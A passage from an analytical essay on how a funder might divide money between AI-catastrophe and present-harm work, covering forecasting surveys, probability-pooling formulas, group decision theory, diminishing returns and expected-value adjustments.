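The probability a person gives depends partly on the format of the question. As part of the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X", after showing them examples that included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

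Each of these answers is at least 600,000 times smaller than the corresponding percentage, a much larger difference than the one between sceptics and concerned experts. But the second survey both asked for odds and gave examples of very rare events, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the fall. The percentage format may also distort answers, because people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99.

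Experts who have thought about the question before are probably harder to sway, as one of the institute's staff suggested, but the institute ran this comparison only on the public. Even a much weaker effect on experts would matter. If a change of format cut the AI experts' 3% by a factor of a thousand, to 0.003%, catastrophe work in the running example would go from 3 times the weight of present-harm work to 0.003 times.

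The answers also depend on who is asked. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, asked an adapted version of the question beforehand, gave a median answer between 40% and 60%. Two years of AI progress between the surveys may explain part of the difference, but people who choose to attend an evening on AI risk are also more likely to be worried about it. In February 2026, 59 people who work on existential risks answered a similar question with probabilities from 5% to 95% and a median of 25%.

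The tournament also had selection problems. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists selection, framing and anchoring among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. The panel's repeated questions make it easier to tell a change of mind from a change in who answered, but they can't correct for a panel that was unrepresentative from the start.

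### What short-run accuracy says about the long run

Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields have been almost equally accurate so far, so a funder cannot use their records to choose between them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups did far better than the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

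Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
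| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Rapid improvement in language models led to all four outcomes, so they are closer to a single test, which would favour the experts by only about three to one. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were independent.

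Later results also suggest that forecasters are still too cautious. In the panel's spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

The superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress. They may also be underestimating extinction risk, but their error about speed doesn't show that, because the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration already expected very capable AI this century. The panel's forecasts give a rough idea of how much speed matters. The median expert put the chance of mass death by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, a factor of five. Multiplying the sceptics' 0.12% by five would give 0.6%, still far below 20%.

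In the tournament, accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. The most and least worried participants had made similar forecasts about the near future, so scoring those forecasts could hardly separate them. Another difficulty is that a rule which always predicts no change will keep scoring well until a catastrophe happens. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that accuracy feedback on such risks is slow and that good short-run stand-ins for them are hard to find.

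Very small probabilities are also hard to check in any field. If a forecaster gives a thousand unrelated events a 0.1% chance each, about one should happen, so it would take several thousand such forecasts to show whether 0.1% was roughly right. No one has a record like that for events at all similar to human extinction. The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030, and the results will at least show whether the forecasters who were more accurate over eight years tend to hold any particular view of the risk.

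### Whether to use the numbers at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concluded in 2024 that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and astronomers can estimate that of an asteroid strike from craters and the laws of motion. Estimates of extinction from AI rest only on personal judgement, because there is no record of similar events and no accepted theory. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a government needs a better justification than personal judgement before it restricts what people may do.

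The evidence on wording and track records supports much of this. Narayanan does not object to forecasting as such, and co-wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the paper that launched the panel. Many of the panel's questions are about the next few years, so forecasters can be shown to be wrong.

Unlike a government, a funder is giving away money rather than restricting anyone, and it can't postpone the decision until the evidence is good. If it accepts the stakes ratio and the curve in the running example and splits the $100 million equally, it is acting as if it put the risk at 1%. This is true whether or not anyone writes that number down, but writing it down at least lets the advisers argue about it.

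This reply doesn't make the estimates more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor would still be right to object if the funder entered a survey's median as p and treated the resulting split as a finding. The surveys are better at showing how wide a range of probabilities the funder has to allow for. The two camps in the 2023 collaboration ended at 0.12% and 20% for AI-caused extinction or collapse by 2100. A funder can work out what it would do at each figure before deciding whether to combine them.

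## Combining probabilities that differ a hundredfold

The funder in the running example needs a single value of p, but its advisers' probabilities differ a hundredfold. It can pool them, which means combining them into one probability with a formula. Given 10% and 0.1%, one standard formula produces 5.05% and another produces 1.04%. The choice of formula therefore determines whether catastrophe work counts five times as much as present-harm work or about the same.

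### Three formulas

The arithmetic mean adds up the n advisers' probabilities and divides by n:

pooled p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

With half the advisers at 10% and half at 0.1%, this gives 5.05%.

The geometric mean of odds uses odds instead, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. The funder multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

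odds = p / (1 − p)

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

pooled p = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

In the running example the pooled odds are about 1 to 95, which is a probability of 1.04%.

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order, or the point halfway between the two middle answers if there is an even number of them. Extreme answers usually have little effect on it, but it is unstable when people split evenly between two distant answers. If 50 advisers say 10% and 50 say 0.1%, the median is 5.05%, but if one adviser switches, it becomes 10% or 0.1%.

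| Answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half 10%, half 0.1% | 5.05% | 1.04% | 5.05% |
| Half 20%, half 0.1% | 10.05% | 1.56% | 10.05% |
| Half 10%, half one in a million | 5.00% | 0.03% | 5.00% |
| Nine at 10%, one at one in a billion | 9.0% | 1.7% | 10% |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest answers because it counts differences in percentage points. An adviser who goes from 10% to 20% adds ten points to the total before averaging, whereas one at 0.1% can lower it by at most a tenth of a point.

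The geometric mean treats differences as ratios, and one probability can be any number of times smaller than another. In the last row, one adviser out of ten lowers the pooled figure from 10% to 1.7%. If that adviser had written one in a million, the pooled figure would have been 3.4%. The result can therefore depend on how many zeros somebody happened to type. Some participants in the 2022 tournament answered exactly zero. One such answer makes the pooled figure zero whatever the others think, unless somebody else is certain of catastrophe, in which case the formula gives no answer.

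### Merged events and new evidence

Suppose two advisers both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. One assigns 9 percentage points to AI systems escaping control and 1 to people misusing AI, and the other does the reverse. The funder pools their answers for each danger separately, then adds the results. The arithmetic mean gives 5% for each danger and 10% in total, as it should, since both advisers gave that total.

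Logarithmic pooling extends the geometric mean of odds to more than two outcomes. It takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome, including "no catastrophe", and scales the results so they add up to 100%. Here it gives about 3.1% for each danger and 6.25% in total, although both advisers put the total at 10%. Elkin and Pettigrew show the same effect in *Opinion Pooling* by splitting rain into heavy and light.

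Linear pooling, which takes a plain or weighted arithmetic mean, is the only method that reliably avoids this. With at least three possible outcomes, a formula must be a weighted arithmetic mean if the pooled probability of each event depends only on people's probabilities for that event and the formula leaves opinions unchanged when they are all identical. Dietrich and List (2014) point out in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that nobody can manipulate a linear pool by adding or removing categories. With logarithmic pooling, a staff member who wanted a lower p could sometimes get one by listing more kinds of catastrophe.

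Logarithmic pooling does better when new evidence arrives. Suppose a test of an AI model produces a worrying result that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, every adviser should multiply their odds of catastrophe by ten. The geometric mean of the odds also rises tenfold, so the pooled probability goes from 1.04% to 9.5% whether the funder pools before or after the advisers update.

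The arithmetic mean gives different answers depending on whether the funder pools the probabilities before or after they are revised in light of the test report. If the funder pools first and then revises the 5.05%, it gets 34.7%. If the advisers first revise their own figures, to 52.6% and 1.0%, the average is 26.8%. Someone who controlled the date of the report could exploit the difference.

### Rival theories or noisy readings

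Which formula is better depends mostly on why the advisers disagree. Suppose a funder is given one of two sealed boxes, chosen by coin toss. Each holds 1,000 balls, with 100 red balls in one box and a single red ball in the other. The chance of drawing a red ball is 5.05%, and anyone who sold insurance against red at a price based on 1.04% would lose money in the long run. The arithmetic mean is right for the same reason if one group of advisers has the correct theory of AI and the funder has no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging the probabilities in a similar case, where two experts give 10% and 1% and there is no way to tell whom to trust.

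The geometric mean suits advisers who interpret the same evidence with some error. If each adviser is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the errors tend to cancel in the geometric mean of their odds, but not in the average of their probabilities. Dietrich and List favour logarithmic pooling when people differ only in how they interpret the same information. They think linear pooling can be defended as a fair procedure but not as a way to find the truth. That seems too harsh in a case like the two boxes.

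The advisers in the running example have read the same papers, which fits the comparison to instruments. But the sceptics and the concerned experts in the 2023 collaboration started from different views of how the world changes, and neither view looks like a mistaken version of the other. A reasonable compromise is to take the geometric mean within each camp, where the differences are more like errors, and then the arithmetic mean of the camps' results. This doesn't help much if opinions are spread evenly, with no obvious camps.

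Even when everyone interprets their evidence correctly, the right formula for combining their probabilities can depend on the question. Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* describes two people who each watch a different 100 tosses of the same coin. One sees 70 heads and the other 30. Averaging their probabilities of heads on the next toss gives about 50%, which is what all 200 tosses support. But if they average their beliefs about how biased the coin is, they will conclude that it is probably biased one way or the other. Geometric pooling of those beliefs correctly centres on a fair coin, but with only as much confidence as 100 tosses would justify, not 200.

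If one adviser's probability came from a record of 100 catastrophes in 1,000 comparable worlds, and the other's from a record of 1 in another 1,000, the combined record would be 101 in 2,000, or 5.05%, but nobody has such records for AI.

All three formulas fail when advisers hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two advisers both started at 1%, and each then found independent evidence that moved them to 10%. Their combined evidence justifies about 55%, but every formula above gives 10%. If one adviser is at 10% and the other at 0.1%, the right answer depends on their starting probabilities. It is about 1.1% if both started at 1%, but 0.1% if both started at 10%, because then only the second adviser has found any evidence.

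*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) gives a more extreme example. Two people each draw a ball from an urn in which 1% of the balls are white, look at it privately and put it back. Each then gives the probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 1%, because the total is even only if the other person drew a white one too. If both answer 1%, then both drew white and the total is certainly even, yet any average of their answers is 1%. They could correct the mistake by telling each other their answers, which is a good reason to let advisers talk before anyone pools their numbers. Pettigrew and Weisberg add that it is often easier to ask people for their evidence than to reconstruct it from their probabilities.

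### Weighting by track record

The funder can also give some advisers more weight. Linear pooling multiplies each probability by a weight, and the weights add up to one. Logarithmic pooling uses the weights as exponents instead.

Elkin and Pettigrew explain a result by Howard Raiffa that connects these weights to track records. When evidence arrives, the funder should multiply each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to the evidence, then rescale the weights so they add up to one. In the worrying test example, the 10% group would have considered the result nearly twice as likely as the 0.1% group would, so its weight rises from 50% to 65%. The average of the revised probabilities is then 34.7%, the same as the funder gets by pooling first. Linear pooling is inconsistent with Bayes' rule only if the weights stay fixed.

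The arithmetic mean would fall from 5.05% to 1.04% only if the 10% group's weight dropped from a half to just under a tenth. To justify that change, the funder would need to see outcomes that the 0.1% group had rated about nine and a half times as likely as the 10% group had. Track records provide nothing close to this, since the most and least worried forecasters in the tournament did about equally well on short-run questions. The choice of formula therefore affects the result more than anything the funder could currently learn from past forecasts.

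Dietrich and List warn that linear pooling can produce probabilities that don't add up when the weights vary by event. A funder could run into this problem by giving engineers more weight on how fast AI will improve and political scientists more weight on how governments would react. The funder can still ask each group only about its own subject and build p from the parts, but that means constructing a model, which goes beyond pooling opinions.

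### When advisers also differ in values

Pooling is relatively safe in the running example because everyone accepts the same stakes ratio. If every adviser prefers one grant to another, that grant also has the higher expected value at any probability between 0.1% and 10%, because the difference in expected value is linear in p. This guarantee no longer holds once advisers also disagree about how good or bad the outcomes are.

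Consider a proposed grant to help AI companies write joint safety standards. One adviser is 80% sure that the standards will slow AI development, which she wants. The other is 80% sure that they will reassure politicians and speed development up, which he wants. Each scores the outcome they want at +1, the opposite outcome at −2 and no grant at 0. (The figures are invented.) Both advisers support the grant, since each expects

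0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = +0.4

But the average of their scores is (1 − 2) / 2 = −0.5 if development slows, and also −0.5 if it speeds up. A funder that averaged the advisers' scores for each outcome would therefore reject a grant that both recommend, whatever probability it assigned to a slowdown.

Mongin calls this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity", because people want the same thing for conflicting reasons. He gives the example of a poor country whose people all want a foreign organisation to pay for a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end their traditional way of life and are glad of it. The rest treasure that way of life and expect the bridge not to affect it. Mongin argues that the organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to build.

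*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a similar example, in which two men both want to fight a duel. Each man scores winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, so he will fight only if he is more than five-sixths sure of winning. Both men are that sure, but whoever wins, their average score is −2, compared with 0 if they don't fight.

Suppose the funder maximises expected value and its forecast lies somewhere between the two advisers' forecasts. However it combines their views, it can respect their agreement only by favouring one of them. To approve the standards grant, it would have to give one adviser's values more than three-quarters of the weight and put at least a two-thirds chance on the outcome that adviser predicts. Other grants they agree on would push it further towards one adviser, until that adviser decided everything.

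*The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) proves a general result of this kind. It assumes that a group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities, and its values only on its members' values. It also assumes that the group accepts any probabilities on which everyone agrees, and never chooses an option when all its members prefer another. The only way to combine probabilities that meets all these conditions is to adopt one member's probabilities.

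Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) reached a similar conclusion from the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, plus technical conditions that exclude special cases. If the group has to follow its members only when they all strictly prefer an option, every rule that meets these conditions makes one member a dictator. If the group must also follow them when some prefer the option and the rest are indifferent, no rule meets the conditions.

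The most popular solution is to stop treating every agreement as binding. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler require the group to follow a unanimous preference only when its members agree on the probabilities involved. The group can then combine everyone's values and everyone's beliefs, but must combine each linearly. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa and colleagues propose a looser test, under which an agreement counts if some single shared belief would make everyone want the deal. A deal between a founder who is 90% sure that her company will succeed and an investor who puts the chance at 30% passes, because both would still want it if they shared either estimate. The standards grant fails because one supporter wants it only if the chance of a slowdown is above two-thirds, and the other only if that chance is below one-third.

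A funder can apply this test without knowing anyone's exact probabilities, by asking whether the advisers would still back a project if they agreed about what it would do. The agreements Stix and Maas recommended, such as the one on disinformation, would mostly pass, because the two sides' reasons can both be right.

Linear pooling of beliefs can still conflict with Bayes' rule when new evidence arrives. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, showed that a group that maximises expected value and follows Bayes' rule must combine its members' values linearly and their beliefs geometrically. (He assumes that the aggregation rule is continuous and respects unanimity at least when everyone's beliefs are identical.) In his version of the duel, the men learn that one of them does not have a superior weapon after all. By Bayes' rule, the group should now narrowly favour the duel, with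 an expected score of 0.08. Averaging the men's revised beliefs instead gives −0.19, so the group would still oppose it.

According to *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024), when members of a group have private information, even the restricted condition of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler can commit the group to a choice that all of them would reject if they shared what they knew.

### Keeping a range of probabilities

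The funder can also keep the whole range from 0.1% to 10% instead of pooling. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) describes a group whose set of probabilities contains only weighted averages of its members' probabilities, so the group is never uncertain about something on which they all agree. Elkin and Pettigrew show that a range like this has the advantages of both kinds of pooling. It stays consistent when events are merged, and it is the same whether the funder assembles it before or after evidence arrives.

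The main drawback of a range is that it often doesn't determine which budget to choose. Every budget between the two groups' favourites is the best one at some probability in the range, so the funder can't use the range to rule any of them out. To choose among them, the funder needs a further rule, such as minimax regret, which minimizes how far the chosen budget could fall short of the best one available.

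More evidence may not narrow the range. The odds at its upper end are 111 times those at its lower end, and that ratio stays the same if every adviser multiplies their odds by the same factor. After the worrying test result, the range would run from 1.0% to 52.6%. Evidence reduces this ratio only if the advisers interpret it differently from one another.

A range also gives a lot of power to whoever holds the most extreme view. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine an expert who knows how the group forms its range and deliberately submits a figure close to zero or one, which could stretch the range to something like 1% to 99%. Sincere answers can have much the same effect. Across the middle 90% of answers in the tournament, the weight of catastrophe work in the running example would range from 0.0001 to 37. A funder that finds so wide a range useless has to decide whose answers to leave out, which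 is much like deciding how much weight to give each adviser.

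## Dividing by expected value when returns diminish

A funder that wants to do the most expected good can start from any split of its budget and ask where the next million dollars would do more good. If catastrophe work would benefit more, the funder moves a million there from present-harm work and asks again. Because returns diminish, each move lowers the marginal return on catastrophe work and raises the one on present-harm work. The funder should stop when the two are equal, since a further move would lose more good than it gained.

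In the running example the good done is log x + (p × 100) × log y. The slope of a logarithm is proportional to one over the amount, so the next dollar does good in proportion to 1/x in present-harm work and 100p/y in catastrophe work. Setting these equal gives:

1/x = 100p / y, so y = 100p × x

catastrophe share = y / (x + y) = 100p / (1 + 100p)

With logarithmic returns, each body of work gets money in proportion to its weight.

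| Whose probability | p | Catastrophe work | Present-harm work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10% group | 10% | $91 million | $9 million |
| The 0.1% group | 0.1% | $9 million | $91 million |
| Arithmetic pool | 5.05% | $84 million | $16 million |
| Geometric pool | 1.04% | $51 million | $49 million |

The two groups' probabilities differ by a factor of 100, but their catastrophe budgets differ by a factor of only 10. Changing the pooling formula shifts about a third of the money. An adviser who put p at one in a million would give catastrophe work $10,000.

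Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes equalising marginal returns as the organisation's traditional approach but mentions a weakness. For many of its best grants, staff had to recruit a founder or help set up an organisation before there was anything to fund. A funder that only compares the returns on the next dollar across existing proposals would miss grants like these.

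### How quickly returns fall

If returns didn't diminish at all, a dollar of catastrophe work would do 5.05 times as much good as a dollar of present-harm work at the arithmetic pool, and the funder should give it the whole budget. Karnofsky's guess, that ten times the money does about twice as much good, lies between this and the logarithm. Applied at every level of spending, it makes the good done proportional to spending raised to the power 0.301, because 10 to that power is 2. For any such power a below 1, equal marginal returns require:

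y / x = (100p)^(1 / (1 − a))

At the arithmetic pool this ratio is about 10, so catastrophe work gets 91%.

| Catastrophe share at | No diminishing returns | Ten times the money does twice as much | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 10% | 100% | 96% | 91% |
| p = 5.05% | 100% | 91% | 84% |
| p = 1.04% | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| p = 0.1% | 0% | 4% | 9% |

Without diminishing returns, a funder would spend everything on catastrophe work at p = 1.04% and nothing on it at p = 0.99%. The two columns with diminishing returns differ by at most seven percentage points, so a funder that is confident returns diminish about this fast should focus more on estimating p than on finding the exact curve.

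Returns could fall more slowly than the logarithm implies. Cotton-Barratt considered researchers who have no idea which problems are easy and therefore work on all of them in parallel. In a field of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, doubling effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units then lowers the marginal return by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 under the logarithm. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9. If returns fell as slowly as in the 100-problem case throughout both bodies of work, the catastrophe share at the arithmetic pool would be 97%. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the slower decline is realistic, because it comes from the field running out of problems, and research usually raises new ones.

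### Ten worldviews, one of them five times as good

Diminishing returns can justify funding a cause that looks much worse than another. Karnofsky imagines ten worldviews, one of which favours giving that is five times as good as what the other nine favour. Say that $10 million does 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 unit under each of the others, and that ten times the money does twice as much. With $100 million, the funder gets:

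spread evenly: 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 units

all on the best: 2 × 5 = 10 units

If the best worldview were k times as good as the others, spreading would give k + 9 units and concentrating would give 2k, so spreading does more good only when k is below 9. Some real ratios are much larger, such as the 10,000 between hen campaigns and malaria nets for a donor who values hens and people equally. Concentrating can also do more good at a smaller k if returns fall slowly. If the best worldview is five times as good as the others, concentrating does more good once ten times the money achieves more than 2.8 times as much.

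The funder can also do better than an even spread by equalizing marginal returns. On the same curve, this gives the best worldview about $53 million and each of the others about $5.3 million, for a total of 15.7 units. Every worldview always gets some money under this rule, but at a ratio of 10,000 the other nine would share about $1,700.

Karnofsky adds a version in which the funder has made mistakes. Unknown to it, one of the ten worldviews is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing. Spreading is then sure to collect at least 1,008 units. Concentrating on the apparent favourite has a one-in-ten chance of hitting the 1,000 and a one-in-ten chance of hitting the zero, so its expected value is:

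2 × (0.1 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.8 × 5) = 208 units

This argument is weaker for a funder with only two options. If one is worth 1,000 and the other nothing, and the funder can't tell which, an even split does about 1.6 times as well as giving everything to one, compared with nearly five times in Karnofsky's version. The argument also assumes that a huge surprise is as likely in an ordinary-looking cause as in the favourite.

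### What a dollar changes in each scenario

A probable scenario doesn't automatically deserve more money than an improbable one. Suppose a funder thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will progress slowly and a 20% chance that it will progress fast. Another million dollars of research suited to slow progress would lower the risk in that scenario by 0.01 percentage points, because many other people will have decades to do the same work. A million spent preparing for fast progress would lower the risk in that scenario by 0.1 points. (The figures are invented.) The expected reductions are:

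slow: 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 points

fast: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 points

The next million should go to the less likely scenario. If the research would arrive too late to matter when progress is fast, the money should go to the more likely scenario instead, even with the same probabilities.

How much good a dollar does may depend on AI progress. Coefficient Giving concluded in early 2025 that better models had made experimental safety research more tractable, and that a lack of money and talent, rather than of promising approaches, was now holding the field back. More capable AI could therefore make grants more effective while also increasing the danger.

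In Jones's model of how much a society should spend, spending on safety divided by spending on consumption should equal:

effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Multiplying an effectiveness of 0.01 by a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption gives 0.018, which means spending about 1.8% of GDP. If the risk were ten times as high but the spending a tenth as effective, the answer would be the same. Jones finds that a society should spend nothing in some scenarios, mainly where the risk is low and the available ways to reduce it work poorly.

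*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year even if the probability of doom is about 1%, and concludes that the underinvestment in safety is "colossal". However, the calculation assumes that the payment removes the risk completely. A research programme that removed a hundredth of the risk would be worth far less.

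A model of a single AI company separates probability from leverage in a similar way. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether extra computing power for safety research should come from the company's customers or from its research on more capable models. The better source depends on the share of computing power that customers would get once that research is finished. If the share is above 63.5%, customers are the better source, and this threshold is the same whether the initial probability of catastrophe is 75% or 25%. The extra computing power reduces the same danger wherever it comes from, so the size of the danger doesn't affect which source is better.

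Gan's results also show a limit of the running example, which multiplies by p. Extra safety research paid for by customers cuts the 75% risk to 51% and the 25% risk to 14%. A risk three times as high makes the programme only about 2.2 times as valuable, because people who escape one danger in a very dangerous world may die of the next. Multiplying by p is nearly right at 10% and 0.1%, but it would exaggerate the case for catastrophe work among people who put p at 75%.

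### The case for maximising expected value

A funder that departs from equal marginal returns loses some good by its own standards. Suppose it accepts a p of 5.05%, the stakes ratio and the logarithm, but splits its money evenly because that feels fair. Moving $10 million from present-harm work to catastrophe work would change the total as follows:

loss: log₂(50/40) = 0.32 units

gain: 5.05 × log₂(60/50) = 1.33 units

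The net gain is about one unit, as much as the funder would get by doubling its spending on present harms. If the funder turns down this gain, it needs to explain which of its stated beliefs it doesn't hold.

*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) makes a related argument against giving each cause a fixed amount every year. Fixed amounts imply that the funder values the causes differently from one year to the next. For example, the last million dollars of present-harm work might help 1,000 people this year and 3,000 next year, while the last million of catastrophe work achieves the same in both. Moving a million to catastrophe work this year and a million back next year would help 2,000 more people through present-harm work and leave catastrophe work no worse off. This is better regardless of how the funder compares the two causes. The post concedes that such improvements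 are hard to find and that letting causes trade with each other would probably fix the flaw.

These arguments depend on the funder believing its own inputs, but not on luck evening out over many grants. Most catastrophe grants depend on the same event, so their results can't average out as those of many unrelated bets would.

### When the least reliable numbers decide

Under the arithmetic pool, catastrophe work gets 34% of the budget if the stakes ratio is 10, 84% if it is 100, and 98% if it is 1,000. With the ratio at 100, the catastrophe share falls to 77% if present-harm grants do one and a half times as much good as the funder thought, and rises to 88% if they do two-thirds as much. The stakes ratio therefore influences the budget much more than the estimate of what present-harm grants achieve, even though evaluators can often measure the latter and the stakes ratio is close to a guess.

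Karnofsky, who also co-founded GiveWell, objected to this kind of calculation in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). If you could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but wildly guessed that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives, a simple expected-value calculation would favour the research. If donors gave this way, charities would also have a reason to advertise high estimates and hide the details.

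His solution was to treat an estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, meaning what one would have expected before seeing the estimate. The website BeerAdvocate, for example, gave every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three real five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70, so the second ranks higher, as most people would want.

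For charities, GiveWell proposed weighting the prior and the estimate by one over their variances (the variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread). Suppose the funder's experience is that a new cause does about as much good per dollar as its usual grants, so the prior for the stakes ratio is 1, with a standard deviation of 10. Its estimate of 100 has an error with a standard deviation of 30. The weights are 1/100 and 1/900, so the prior counts nine times as much as the estimate:

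adjusted ratio = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9

At the arithmetic pool the catastrophe share falls from 84% to 36%.

This is still expected-value reasoning, and it answers the objection that a wild guess counts as much as a careful measurement. But the result depends on the standard deviation chosen for the prior. If it were 30 instead of 10, the adjusted ratio would be 50.5 and the catastrophe share 72%. One reader of *How much do you believe your results*, a post about the same problem, concluded that the answer is extremely sensitive to how one models the spread of true quality and the noise. BeerAdvocate could calculate its average rating, but nobody has a list of comparable causes with known results from which to calculate a prior for catastrophe work.

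The shape of the prior matters too. With the bell-shaped prior above, a true ratio of 100 would be almost ten standard deviations from the average, so the funder would have practically ruled it out before looking at any evidence. GiveWell also allowed for using logarithms, which makes very large ratios less surprising. If the typical ratio is 1 and both the prior and the error have a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the median estimate falls from 100 to 10, but the expected ratio is still about 38 because there is a small chance that the true ratio is enormous.

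Shrinking estimates toward the prior can also go too far. When the prior is 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the error is as large as the estimate X, the adjusted value is X / (X² + 1). A claim of 100 then counts for less than a claim of 10. This is sensible when a stranger makes extravagant claims, but not when the larger claim has better evidence behind it.

The same adjustment shouldn't automatically apply to the advisers' probabilities. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration already started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, so pulling their figures towards a low prior would count that fact twice. The adjustment makes more sense for the stakes ratio, particularly its estimate of what research can achieve.

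Another reason for shrinking is the optimizer's curse. Whoever picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one that was overestimated. If twenty causes all do 10 units of good and each estimate has a standard deviation of 3, the highest estimate will average about 15.6. The effect is smaller with two options, but it may still have misled people who settled on AI after comparing a long list of causes. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) notes that Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, recommended Bayesian adjustments, but expresses doubt that these solve the problem.

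Karnofsky thought an explicit formula could rarely make the adjustment well. In GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, he also objected to treating a well-understood calculation and a poorly understood one as equivalent just because they give the same expected value. In 2011 he preferred strong evidence of a lot of good to weak evidence of far more, and he relied on intuition for the rest. A funder can do this too, but its advisers will then have to argue about intuitions instead of numbers.

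### Whether a high risk lowers the stakes

The running example uses the same stakes ratio, 100, for everyone, whatever they think p is. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk can make preventing a catastrophe less valuable, because humanity may soon die out from something else.

His simplest model gives every century of human life the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. Surviving this century is then worth v/r, counting this century and all the later ones that humanity can expect. Suppose some action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of survival by f × r, so its value is:

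f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth exactly as much when the risk is 20% as when it is 2%, because a higher risk leaves less of a future to save. If later centuries are more valuable than this one, a higher risk makes the work less valuable. For example, if value grows steadily with each century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half a century of present human life when the risk is 20%, and 50 centuries when it is 0.2%.

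In the running example, the simplest model would end the disagreement about the budget. Suppose a stakes ratio of 100 is right for someone who puts p at 1%. The 10% group should then use a ratio of 10, and the 0.1% group should use 1,000. Both groups would weight the two bodies of work equally and split the money evenly. This follows only if each group expects the risk to stay at its own estimate every century and most of the stakes lie in the distant future.

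The result changes if the danger is temporary. The next table assumes that the risk is 20% per century for now and falls later if humanity survives. It shows the value, in centuries of human life, of removing a tenth of this century's risk.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

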